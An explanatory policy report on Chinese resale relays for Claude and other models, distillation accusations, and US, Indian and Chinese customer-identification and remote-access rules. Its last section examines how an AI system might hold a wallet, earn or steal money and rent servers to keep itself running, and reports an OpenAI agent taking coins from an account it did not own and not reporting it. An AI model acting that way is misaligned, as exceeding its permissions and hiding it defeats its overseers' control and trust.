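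Chinese users call these relays "transfer stations". According to Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, they sit in the middle of a supply chain. Account merchants collect accounts in bulk, and the relay's operator pools them and issues its own access keys to customers. Some customers are resellers who repackage the access for individuals. Almost nobody runs the whole chain, so when a developer closes some accounts or a relay shuts down, the other businesses can quickly find new partners. Some relays recruit sales agents, who keep 20% to 40% of their sales, according to Tech星球's *倒卖Token，隐秘的中转站生意有多暴利*, a Chinese report on the trade.

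Anthropic began asking selected users for a government photo ID and a live selfie in April 2026. But one relay operator told the Chinese news magazine 中国新闻周刊 that a single account had served several dozen people in a day (*这门“躺赚”的生意，要凉了？*, 2026). Qian also describes a trade in accounts that other people have verified with their own faces and documents.

The end users usually pay the relay through WeChat or Alipay, which link accounts to real names, so the Chinese police could probably identify many of them far more easily than Anthropic could.

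Relays often charge about a tenth of the official price. Some operators resell promotional credit or divide a flat-rate subscription among many users, and some use accounts bought with stolen cards. Others cheat their customers. Qian reports that German researchers audited 17 relays and found that access sold as Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical test, compared with about 84% for the real model. Operators can also keep every request and answer and sell them as training data, although how often they do this is unknown. 中国新闻周刊 describes a separate test of more than 400 relays, in which nine injected malicious code into their answers and one took cryptocurrency from a researcher's wallet.

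Some of the access that resellers sell is stolen. Techzine reports that decoy servers recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026 in a campaign that hijacked AI systems and resold access to them. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) puts some victims' fraudulent cloud bills in the hundreds of thousands of dollars. In such cases, even a correct identity check identifies only the account holder, who is the victim.

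### The distillation cases

Most public knowledge of these relays comes from a dispute over distillation, which means training one AI model on another's outputs. Developers routinely distill their own large models into cheaper ones, but American developers forbid customers from using the models' outputs to build competing models.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026).

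| Company | Exchanges | Main targets | Anthropic's evidence for who was behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Use of tools, coding, computer vision | Metadata that matched public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, use of tools | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fit its product plans |

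The average is about 700 exchanges per account, which one busy programmer could easily reach. Anthropic noticed the campaigns because many accounts sent near-identical requests aimed at the same few abilities. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

OpenAI made similar accusations in a memo to a House of Representatives committee the same month. According to Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI believed DeepSeek employees had accessed its models through third-party routers that hid where requests came from. The memo also mentioned networks of "unauthorized resellers". In April a White House memo accused Chinese organizations of using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" (quoted in ASIS International, *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*).

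The FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) made the broadest accusation in September. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory, they accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from U.S. companies' models in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's knowledge. They described several routes to the models, including cloud companies, aggregators that hide details about the user, relays, and subscriptions bought in bulk and shared among developers.

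Three weeks later, OpenAI announced that it had disrupted a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* traces the activity back to the first week of July. OpenAI linked part of it to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company offered no hard evidence.

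The Chinese government rejected the September advisory the next day, according to AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*. It had already responded to an earlier accusation that Moonshot built its Kimi K3 model this way. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* says the government flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries. That argument is true of distillation in general, but it doesn't address the fraudulent accounts.

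Anthropic's case is the most detailed because it gives separate counts and reasons for each company, but Anthropic has not published the underlying logs and competes with the companies it accuses. The agencies' advisory dates DeepSeek's distillation to between late 2024 and mid-2025, yet its list of models used includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out after that period, in August and September 2025. The agencies may also have relied on data from the American developers, in which case the advisory is not independent confirmation. Large-scale distillation quite likely took place, but the exact amounts and each company's share are less certain.

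Qian argues that American officials misread the market when they describe the relays as simply a tool of these companies, because the customers also include professors, students, programmers and hobbyists. Anthropic's own findings support this. One network it identified, with more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts, mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. This mixing makes distillation harder to detect, and it makes the number of accounts in a network a poor measure of how much distillation the network carries.

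### How large the trade is

The best measurements come from the security company Team Cymru, which scans the internet for relays. Markovic (2026), in *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI*, reports that Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning data and later more than 80,000. The later figure may reflect better searching as well as growth. The relays were spread over 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11% of them, so no single company could shut down most of the trade. But 87% of the first 10,867 ran the same publicly available program.

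The number of customers cannot be inferred from the number of relays, because one relay may serve thousands of people while another may belong to a programmer who set it up for personal use. The researchers saw more than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong connect to one cluster of 304 relays and upload about 14 terabytes in eight days. That is roughly 440 megabytes per address per day, or more than 100 million tokens of plain text. Either many people shared each address or much of the traffic was something other than text.

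Seventeen relays sent about 81 gigabytes directly to Anthropic and received 1.4 gigabytes back. The researchers thought this 58-to-1 ratio could fit large-scale automated querying, but they couldn't read the requests. Ordinary programming could also explain it, because a coding assistant typically resends the whole conversation and the relevant files with each request. At about four bytes per token, 81 gigabytes is at most 20 billion tokens, or 0.1% of what OpenRouter handled in one day in September.

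Other evidence is anecdotal or comes from sellers. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* describes an office building in Beijing where, according to one occupant, six of about 30 tenants sold access to Claude. Justin Sun, the founder of the Tron blockchain, launched a subsidized resale service in May and claimed 1.7 million registered users within a week, according to Tech星球. Registration is free, so the number of paying customers is probably much lower. There is no reliable figure for the trade's total revenue.

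One operator put the cost of starting a resale business at 2,000 to 5,000 yuan, or about $300 to $700. Chinese authorities have begun to make the business riskier. Shanghai police detained a relay operator for 37 days for obtaining model access illegally, according to the operator's own account in May 2026. In June, the Ministry of State Security warned users about data theft. Another operator reported that a supplier now refuses resellers who lack a license to run an internet business.

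### Hosting firms that ask no questions

Some hosting companies advertise that they don't want to know who their customers are. Many collect less data but still remove customers who attack other people. "Bulletproof" hosts go further and promise to ignore complaints and police requests. Investigators can work with a company that doesn't know its customers' names but will preserve a server's contents, whereas a bulletproof host may warn the customer or move them to another address.

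Even a bulletproof host usually needs someone else's building, electricity and internet connection, so police can act against it in the country where its machines are. In November 2025, Dutch police seized about 250 physical servers that ran thousands of virtual ones. The company that rented them out had promised its customers complete anonymity and had appeared in more than 80 investigations since 2022.

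Governments can sanction companies whose owners the police cannot reach. In February 2025 the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Zservers, a Russian host that had served the LockBit ransomware group. Canadian police had searched a LockBit member's home in 2022 and found a laptop connected to an IP address that Zservers had subleased. The US Treasury sanctioned Aeza Group, another Russian host, in July 2025 and Media Land in November. American companies may not sell servers, connections or payment services to a sanctioned host.

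A sanction works only if suppliers recognize the sanctioned customer. According to the Treasury, Aeza responded to sanctions by moving its network addresses to a British company called Hypercore, which the Treasury then sanctioned too. A data center might find such a connection by looking for the new company's beneficial owner.

In criminal cases, the difficulty is proving what the host knew. German police raided a host in a former military bunker in 2019, and in 2021 a court convicted eight people of forming a criminal organization. But it acquitted them of aiding their customers' roughly 249,000 alleged crimes, because prosecutors had not proved that the defendants knew about the individual acts. A host that asks its customers no questions can therefore be harder to convict of aiding their crimes.

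These cases concern ordinary servers used for malware, fraud and stolen data, so they are weak evidence that anyone can rent many GPUs this way. A server with eight H100s costs roughly $300,000, and a bulletproof host that expects the police to seize its machines has a strong reason to buy cheaper ones. It could instead resell someone else's GPUs, but the owner could cut it off.

### What a provider can infer about a reseller's customers

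A provider that doesn't know the end users can often still tell that there are many of them. Many supposedly separate accounts may pay with the same card, or hundreds may share a network address because they connect through one server. A reseller's combined traffic may also continue day and night, without the breaks one person would take to sleep. A new account that immediately uses its full allowance looks more like part of a pool than like a new customer. The September advisory recommends watching for such mismatches between a subscription and its use, and sharing the results among developers, cloud companies and aggregators.

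The owner of rented GPUs can see less of the work but can still measure how busy the GPUs are. A server that answers people's requests is usually busiest when those people are awake, which hints at their time zone. A training run usually keeps all its GPUs evenly busy for days or weeks. Neither pattern shows what the model is for. A model developer receives the full text of every request but may be unable to tell which requests in a pool came from the same person.

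All these clues have innocent explanations. A university may send thousands of students through one address, and a company may pay for hundreds of accounts with one card. Suppose a developer has one million accounts, and 10,000 of them belong to resellers. If its detection system catches 95% of the reseller accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will flag 9,500 reseller accounts and 9,900 ordinary ones. If the developer bans every flagged account, more than half of the banned accounts will belong to innocent customers.

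新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), citing OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, reports that OpenAI now bans thousands and sometimes tens of thousands of accounts a week in coordinated networks. Chinese users complained of a wave of bans on November 8. Many had shared or resold accounts, but some insisted they had used only their own, according to 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026). OpenAI had not explained the bans at the time, so it is unclear how many were mistakes. It had recently limited how many paid accounts could use the same card or device, and from November 20 its policies required companies that resell access to get its approval.

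OpenAI would still need an approved reseller's records, or a mistake by a customer, to identify the reseller's customers. Anthropic traced some requests to individual researchers at DeepSeek, but it had 150,000 exchanges and could compare them with information about a well-known company. Someone who sends a few hundred ordinary requests through a relay leaves much less evidence.

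## Customer-identification rules for cloud providers and resellers

OpenAI can change its policy on resellers at any time, and its competitors may not have one. In January 2024 the US government proposed a rule that would require American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers, including those who buy through a foreign reseller, but it has not taken effect. Another American rule, in force since November 19, 2026, requires data centers to investigate their customers, but it is intended for large users from certain countries. India and China have broader rules that also cover small customers.

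### The American proposal of 2024

The proposal covers infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the renting of servers, storage or GPUs over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, wrote it to carry out two executive orders. An American provider would have to do three things:

- verify the identity of every foreign person who opens or maintains an account;
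- make its foreign resellers verify their own foreign customers;
- report to the Commerce Department when a foreign customer, its own or a reseller's, trains a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

The identity check would apply to foreign customers but not to Americans. It has no minimum purchase, so it would cover even a foreigner who rents one GPU for an hour. But a provider can't tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them for some information, and a wallet address doesn't show its owner's nationality.

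The reports on training runs would cover far fewer customers. The Commerce Department would decide which technical features make a model large enough to count. The second of the two orders had provisionally set the threshold at 10^26 calculations, which would take eight H100s running at 40% of their top speed about 1,000 years. Someone who rents GPUs only to run an existing model would not appear in these reports, because they aren't training anything.

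The duty on resellers seems to extend only one step down a chain of sales. The Bureau defines a foreign reseller as a foreign person who has an account with an American provider and uses it to supply IaaS to a third party. In the earlier example, where servers pass from Texas through Germany and Singapore to the final user, the German host has an account with the Texas company, so it is a foreign reseller and must identify the Singapore company. The Singapore company's account is with the German host, so on this definition it isn't a foreign reseller, and nobody has to identify the final user. An American company that resells servers would count as a provider, with all of a provider's duties.

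Providers could apply for an exemption by describing in writing how they follow good security practice to deter abuse. The Commerce Department could then exempt the provider, a type of account or a particular foreign reseller from the identification program. Some commenters opposed any exemptions because they thought these would defeat the rule's purpose.

### What the repeal of one order left standing

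The proposal is based on two executive orders. Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on January 19, 2021, the last full day of his first term. Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a broad order on AI, in October 2023. Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, and left his own in place.

The duties to report training runs and to make foreign resellers check their customers both came from the revoked order. The duty to identify foreign account holders came from the 2021 order and still has a legal basis, as do two "special measures" that let the Commerce Department ban or restrict accounts. One applies to foreign countries where many people resell or obtain American cloud services for cyberattacks, and the other to particular foreigners with a pattern of doing so. The department could therefore cut off a foreign reseller that habitually serves hackers, but only after an investigation.

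The 2021 order may also support some checks on resellers' customers. It directs the Commerce Department to set out how providers verify foreigners "acting as a lessee or sub-lessee", and someone who rents from a reseller is arguably a sub-lessee. A new rule could rely on that wording, but its legal basis would be weaker than if an order explicitly named resellers.

The United States does not appear to have issued a final rule by December 2026. American cloud companies therefore have no general duty to identify foreign customers, nearly six years after a president first ordered one.

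### The remote-access rule of November 2026

For years, American export controls restricted the sale of advanced chips to Chinese companies but mostly did not cover the rental of the same chips abroad, so a Chinese company that couldn't import H100s could rent them in Malaysia. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this to a January 2009 opinion in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that supplying computing capacity over a network was not subject to its export regulations. The Bureau repeated this conclusion in 2014.

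The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), narrows this opening by requiring a license for the chips rather than for the rental contract. Anyone who exports advanced chips, re-exports them or transfers them within a country needs a license if they know the chips will go to a data center that gives certain companies access to a "significant" volume of computing power. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. The Bureau decides on each application individually.

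The Commerce Department's rule on AI chip sales covers data centers "wherever located". A data center in Norway can need a license if it serves a Chinese company or that company's subsidiary in Ireland. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, instead describes the restrictions as applying to data centers in more than 20 embargoed countries, including China, Iran and North Korea.

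The duty can also arise after the chips have arrived. If a data center begins to supply significant computing power to such a company, the data center's owner or operator, or whoever makes the transfer, must then get a license. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), this applies even to someone who had no part in the original sale. Data centers that already had such customers when the Bureau published the rule have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license to keep serving them. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions".

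That threat is the Bureau's main leverage over a data center abroad. American inspectors can't easily enter a building in Johor, but its owner will probably want the next generation of Nvidia chips. The Bureau has less leverage over an owner who already has all the chips they need.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software that suggests products in an online shop. To rely on this exemption, a data center has to know both who its customer is and what the customer does with the chips, but providers normally avoid looking into customers' work.

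The same rule requires a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customers are. Companies headquartered in the United States don't need one if the exporter files reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). This part of the rule may reduce the number of GPUs for rent in those countries, but it doesn't require anyone to identify the renters.

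The Bureau put the rule into force before asking for comments, which are due by January 19, 2027, so the details may still change.

### How much computing power is "significant"

The threshold is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). To find a chip's TPP, multiply its top speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works with:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number.

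An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800. On 8-bit numbers it is twice as fast, so the result is the same. The threshold is therefore

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s,

or 95 servers with eight GPUs each. At $2.74 per GPU-hour, renting them costs about $1.5 million a month. Newer chips reach the threshold sooner. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so roughly 330 of them are enough.

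A customer can do a lot of computing below this threshold. At 40% of their top speed, 760 H100s perform about 9 × 10^24 operations in a year. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25, so a run of that size would take a little over two years. A developer trying to compete at the frontier in 2026 needs far more computing power than that, and the Bureau says it aims to stop these countries' companies from training advanced models.

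### Linked data centers, resellers and due diligence

The rule adds up the computing power in "linked data centers" so that an operator cannot stay under the threshold by spreading a customer's GPUs over several buildings. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities that are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two buildings that run one customer's training job together would count as linked, but facilities run by two companies in different countries probably would not count just because they share a customer.

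A large customer could stay below the threshold by splitting its use among data centers. Ten unconnected data centers could each supply 700 H100s to the same Chinese company, for a total of 7,000. These separate sites are poorly suited to training one large model, but they could run many copies of a trained one.

The rule's license requirement applies to "direct or indirect access", so it covers at least some resale. Putting a reseller between the data center and a Chinese company doesn't remove the requirement. Data centers and chip exporters must also carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If a newly founded Singapore company wants to rent 800 H100s, the data center has to find out who owns the company and whether it is renting for somebody else.

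A data center can't protect itself by not asking about its customers. American export regulations define "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability that something is true, and investigators may infer that awareness when someone deliberately avoids the facts. A data center that rents 800 GPUs to a reseller with a Chinese parent, Chinese-speaking support staff and no known customers would have trouble claiming ignorance.

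These duties differ from an identity check because the data center needs to know whether a covered company is using a large share of its chips. A reseller with 800 small customers in Europe could satisfy the data center by showing, perhaps from billing records, that none of them comes from a listed country, without naming them. The duty to investigate owners applies to the customers of data centers, foundries and chip exporters. The published summary of the rule has no separate identification program for resellers like the one in the 2024 proposal.

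### Where this leaves a renter of eight GPUs

Eight H100s have a combined TPP of about 127,000, or 1% of the threshold. Even a known Chinese company could rent them without pushing the data center over the threshold, unless the data center had other such customers.

The exception could matter in a large data center. Morrison Foerster's account suggests that the threshold covers the total a data center supplies to all companies from these countries. If so, 95 Chinese companies with one eight-GPU server each would together reach it. To keep count, an operator would then need to know where even its small customers have their headquarters. It might ask every business customer for a country and a company registration number, which is more than many operators ask for now.

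This rule would still not cover an anonymous person, because it depends on where a company has its headquarters, and neither a private person nor a computer program with a wallet has a headquarters. A data center operator may become suspicious of a customer who gives no details, but it does not break the rule by renting them one server.

Decentralized GPU marketplaces are even further from the threshold. Akash had about 334 GPUs available on average in early 2026, so the whole network would have been below the threshold even if every renter had been a Chinese company and every chip an H100. Larger marketplaces have more chips, but the chips' owners don't run them as a unified whole, so these marketplaces are probably not linked data centers.

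*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a Bureau of Industry and Security press release, credits the rule's text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. It says the rule aims to prevent companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing chip restrictions. Since those restrictions concern countries, there is little reason for the rule to address a buyer whose country is unknown and whose purchase is small.

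A US rule published in January 2026 sets conditions for licenses to export certain advanced chips to China (Federal Register, 2026). One condition is that the company receiving the chips will use "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to keep out unauthorized remote users. The condition has no stated minimum purchase, so it could affect small renters. But it applies only to chips exported under these licenses, and its purpose is to exclude prohibited parties.

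### The Remote Access Security Act

The November rule had to work through the chips partly because the underlying law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, covers exports, re-exports and transfers within a country. The act "does not explicitly address remote access", according to *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, 2025). A company challenging the rule in court could argue that renting out a computer is not an export, and could quote the Bureau's own 2009 opinion.

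The Remote Access Security Act would add remote access to export control law. According to CongressDocket's summary, *Remote Access Security Act*, the term covers a foreign person's use, through a network connection, of an item under American jurisdiction. The Bureau of Industry and Security could then require a license for renting out computing power.

The House of Representatives passed the bill on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The Senate received it the next day and referred it to its banking committee. Two Republican and two Democratic senators had already introduced their own version, U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), which went to the same committee. Neither bill appears to have advanced since. Both lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, but given the large House majority, somebody will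 probably reintroduce them.

The act would give the Bureau clearer authority to regulate access, but would not itself require cloud companies to identify anyone. The Bureau could use that authority to write identification rules, or it could restrict only particular countries and companies, as it has done so far. In either case, the act would not cover American renters because it concerns foreign persons.

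### Rules in India, China and Malaysia

India has one of the broadest rules. In April 2022 its national cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, ordered data centers, cloud companies and sellers of virtual servers and virtual private networks (VPNs) to record accurate customer information and keep it for at least five years after the customer leaves. The records must include validated names, addresses and phone numbers, the network addresses the customer used, the purpose of the rental and the customer's ownership structure. The order has no threshold, so it covers a student renting a small server as well as a company renting 1,000 GPUs.

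Several large VPN companies, including ExpressVPN and NordVPN, responded by removing their servers from India. They could continue to serve Indian customers from servers in other countries. A VPN company sells privacy, so it loses more by recording customers' names than a GPU company would, but the episode shows that a strict national rule can lead providers to move their servers abroad instead of identifying their customers.

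China requires real names for most internet services. Under its law against telecom and online fraud, in force since December 2022, companies that sell server hosting, rented server space or cloud services must obtain each customer's real identity. They may not serve anyone who refuses. Chinese resellers of cloud services have the same duty, so the law doesn't rely on the original provider to supervise everyone further down the chain.

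The trade in resold access to AI models shows how a customer-identification rule can fail. The rule lets police identify the person who verified an account, but that person may have sold it months earlier. Chinese law also does little about a renter who pays a server company in Canada with stablecoins.

Malaysia has taken a more limited step since the November rule. CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026) reports that Malaysia has advised its data center operators not to host, lease space to or serve seven companies on an American blacklist. One of them is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of passing Nvidia chips to China. A data center has to know its customers' names to follow this advice, but the advice gives it no reason to investigate customers whose names aren't on the list.

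### Identifying only large customers

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government require providers to identify customers who buy computing power above a threshold, keep records and report high-risk customers. The government would set the threshold to cover development of the most advanced models and exempt other customers, and would adjust it as technology changed. Egan and Heim saw an advantage over controls on chip sales, because a provider can limit a customer's computing power and suspend access at any time, whereas a seller can't take back a chip.

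California's legislature passed a similar rule in 2024 as part of SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. It would have required operators of very large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, roughly one that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train.

A threshold is practical because providers can apply it with the usage records they already keep. Few customers buy enough computing power to train a frontier model, so a provider can investigate each one thoroughly, and the cost is small compared with the millions the customer is spending. Students, hobbyists and small companies fall below the threshold and keep their privacy.

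The same threshold is far too high to catch small purchases. On H100s running at 40% of their top speed, 10^26 operations take about 70 million GPU-hours and cost roughly $190 million, about 12,000 times the $16,000 it costs to rent eight GPUs for a month. Those eight GPUs can still run a copy of a large model that someone else spent a great deal of money to train. As open-weight models improve, buyers can do more with a small rental than they could when researchers first proposed these thresholds.

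Running a model is also easier to split among providers than training one. A developer who needs 10,000 GPUs in one building, joined by fast links, can't rent them eight at a time from 1,250 companies, but someone who wants to run 1,250 copies of a finished model can. Each company would see only a small customer. To add up the purchases, the companies would have to know that the same person made them, which normally requires an identity check, and customers below the threshold are exempt from that check.

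Lawmakers could set the threshold much lower. In the United States, the travel rule for payments applies in full from $3,000, which pays for less than six days' use of eight H100s. A similar threshold for cloud companies would cover the month's rental in the example, but it would also cover a great many startups and university laboratories and so lose much of its appeal.

Egan and Heim designed their scheme to find the developers of frontier models, and a high compute threshold makes sense for that purpose. No single threshold works well both for finding those developers and for finding out who runs a copy of an existing model.

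### What cloud companies object to

The Bureau received 21 comments on an early version of its cloud proposal, and most expected substantial costs. Some asked for a "risk-based" approach, in which a provider checks risky customers more closely. The Bureau accepted that at least some providers would have new costs, and proposed standards that take account of a provider's size, complexity and risks.

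The cost of identity checks matters more for small sales than for large ones. If checking a private individual costs a provider $5, that is 0.03% of a $16,000 rental, but it equals the smallest deposit a renter can make on Akash. The objection about cost is therefore strong for a company with thousands of customers who each spend a few dollars, and weak for one that rents out whole GPU servers. Checking a company and its beneficial owners costs more, but companies also tend to spend more.

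Commenters also raised privacy concerns, asking the Bureau to make sure that providers could process customers' data without breaking European or Californian privacy law. The Bureau replied that those laws either didn't protect the data or made exceptions for it. This reply addresses the legal question better than it addresses the practical risks. Several of the largest cloud companies also develop AI models, so a startup that must explain its ownership and report its training runs may be giving information to a competitor. Small firms would also have to store copies of passports, which could be stolen. A provider could reduce this risk by having a specialist check the documents and keeping only a confirmation, but an investigator would then have to get the customer's name from the specialist.

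Some commenters warned that foreign customers would move to companies based elsewhere. Their warning was about the special measures, but it applies to any duty that binds only American providers. A German company that owns its H100s and rents them out from Frankfurt would have no duties under the 2024 proposal. The customers most likely to move are those who want to avoid a check, so the United States could lose business and learn little about the people it wanted to find.

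The November rule answers this objection better because it covers American chip technology in any country. A customer can't avoid it by choosing a German company with Nvidia chips. But it makes business harder for data centers around the world. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary, the research firm SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the rule. That figure overstates the harm to lawful trade, because delayed contracts may still go ahead with a license and some of the cancelled ones are presumably business the rule was meant to stop.

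A government could combine the two approaches by requiring buyers of advanced chips to check the identity of all their customers, whatever their size. The January 2026 conditions for exports to China are similar. Such a rule would bind foreign data centers and leave customers few places to move to. It would be hard to enforce against small owners, who can buy chips second-hand and may never apply for a license.

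### The rules compared

| Rule | Who is bound | Who is identified | Threshold | Status in December 2026 | Reaches a reseller's customer? | Reaches a decentralized marketplace? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cloud proposal, 2024 | American IaaS providers and, through them, their foreign resellers | Foreign customers | None for identity checks; large models for training reports | Apparently never final; the order behind the reseller duty is revoked | As drafted, yes, one step down the chain | Perhaps American machine owners, but not the program |
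| US remote-access rule, 2026 | Chip exporters and data centers worldwide | Companies with headquarters or a parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country | 12,000,000 TPP, about 760 H100s | In force since November 19, 2026 | Yes, if a covered company gets that much indirectly | Hardly, because owners are small and separate |
| US conditions for chip exports to China, 2026 | Chinese companies that receive the licensed chips | Remote users, to exclude prohibited parties | None stated | Published in January 2026 | Unclear | Only if the licensed chips are on offer there |
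| Remote Access Security Act | Nobody until the Bureau writes rules under it | Depends on those rules | None | Passed by the House; no Senate vote known | Depends on those rules | Depends on those rules |
| India's CERT-In order | Data centers, cloud, virtual server and VPN companies | All customers | None | Issued in 2022 | Yes, if the reseller is itself a covered company | Perhaps individual owners; hard to enforce |
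| China's anti-fraud law | Hosting and cloud companies, among others | All customers | None | In force since December 2022 | Yes, because the reseller has the same duty | Owners in China, but hardly those abroad |
| Egan and Heim's proposal | Compute providers | Customers who could develop frontier models | High and adjustable | Not law | Only if providers can see large users behind a reseller | No, because rentals there are too small |

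## What AI systems have done with wallets and rented compute

An AI system that pays for its own server would usually be too small a customer for compute thresholds to cover. To operate without a person's help, it would have to hold a wallet key, receive money, rent a server and stay running there. Current systems can hold a key and rent a server, but there is less evidence that they can earn a steady income or keep a copy of themselves running when someone tries to remove it.

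### Holding a key

Some AI agents already hold the keys to their own wallets. Wu describes agents that swap coins and lend money without a person approving each payment. Most of this activity happens on Ethereum and networks built on top of it. Agents usually use stablecoins such as USDC because they need predictable prices.

Most operators limit what their agents may spend and do. *The Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for blockchain infrastructure for AI agents, describes wallets that are programs and follow rules set in advance. With a limit of $20 a day, an agent can't rent eight H100s for even one hour. The limit applies only to that wallet, so an agent that generates another key has a second wallet with no limit, but that wallet starts empty.

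Attackers can also trick an agent into unintended actions or extract its key, according to a January 2026 study that Wu cites. Nobody can reverse a blockchain payment made this way. If the agent runs on a rented machine, the machine's owner may also be able to read its memory and copy the key.

Wu also describes an experiment in which the Bitcoin Policy Institute, an American group that promotes bitcoin, gave 36 language models 9,000 scenarios involving decisions about money. The models chose stablecoins for 53% of payments, but chose bitcoin 79% of the time as a long-term store of value. An agent that saved this way would hold most of its money in a coin that no issuer can freeze. However, the choices were hypothetical, and the models may just be repeating advice common in their training data.

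### Payment protocols for agents

The exchange Coinbase developed x402, a protocol that lets software pay for services on the web. It is named after 402, the code that web standards reserved for "payment required". When a program requests a paid service, the server replies with a price and a wallet address. The program signs a stablecoin payment and repeats the request with the signature attached. The server then settles the payment, either itself or through a payment company, and delivers the service.

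The buyer doesn't need an account, so there is no sign-up step where the seller could ask for a name. A payment company can still check the buyer's wallet address against sanctions lists, but this doesn't identify the wallet's owner.

It is hard to tell how much agents spend this way. Transaction counts are easy to inflate, because anyone can write a script that sends a thousand one-cent payments to their own second wallet. The ledger also doesn't show whether an AI model or an ordinary script signed a payment, or whether a company is behind the agent. Wu says the amount of agent activity still needs independent measurement.

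### Earning and stealing money

Eight H100s cost $21.92 an hour, so an AI system running on them would have to earn that much every hour, day and night, to cover its rent. Many freelance programmers charge more than that, and one server can usually work on several jobs at once, so charging enough is less of a difficulty than finding customers, satisfying them and getting paid. Freelance platforms and banks may ask for the system's identity, but a customer can pay into a self-custodied wallet without asking for it.

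Some people have given money to an AI system. In July 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot with an account on X, formerly Twitter. At the yardstick price, this would rent eight GPUs for about three months. However, the chatbot's creator, Andy Ayrey, controlled the wallet, so the gift doesn't show that an AI system can manage money alone.

Running a business is harder for AI agents. In *Claude Coke*, Hollbeck, Peters, von Recum and colleagues (2026) put agents in charge of small companies in a simulated economy. Over 58 runs, many of the companies went bankrupt, often because the agents failed to coordinate. Losses also changed which tools the agents chose, and the researchers had included some harmful ways to escape losses, such as dealing on the dark web. The team repeated its experiments with 16 newer models in December 2026. The bankruptcies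 give reason to doubt that agents can reliably support themselves, but an agent that sells programming work doesn't depend on a supply chain of other agents.

An AI system might instead steal money. Harvey reports in *OpenAI Just Showed That AI Can Drain a Crypto Wallet… on Purpose* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex drained vulnerable smart contracts 72% of the time in a test published in February 2026. The contracts all had weaknesses, so the model would succeed much less often on contracts in general. But a thief needs only a few successes, and one theft of $16,000 would pay for the month.

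A later OpenAI model took coins without anyone asking it to. Tom's Hardware's *Crafty OpenAI agent willingly stole crypto from an account it didn't own* describes a programming job in which GPT-5.6 Sol had to put several smart contracts on Sepolia, a test version of Ethereum. The agent didn't have enough coins for the network fees, so it took some from another account without permission, finished the job and didn't report taking them. Sepolia's coins are worthless, so nobody lost money, and knowing this may have affected the model's behavior.

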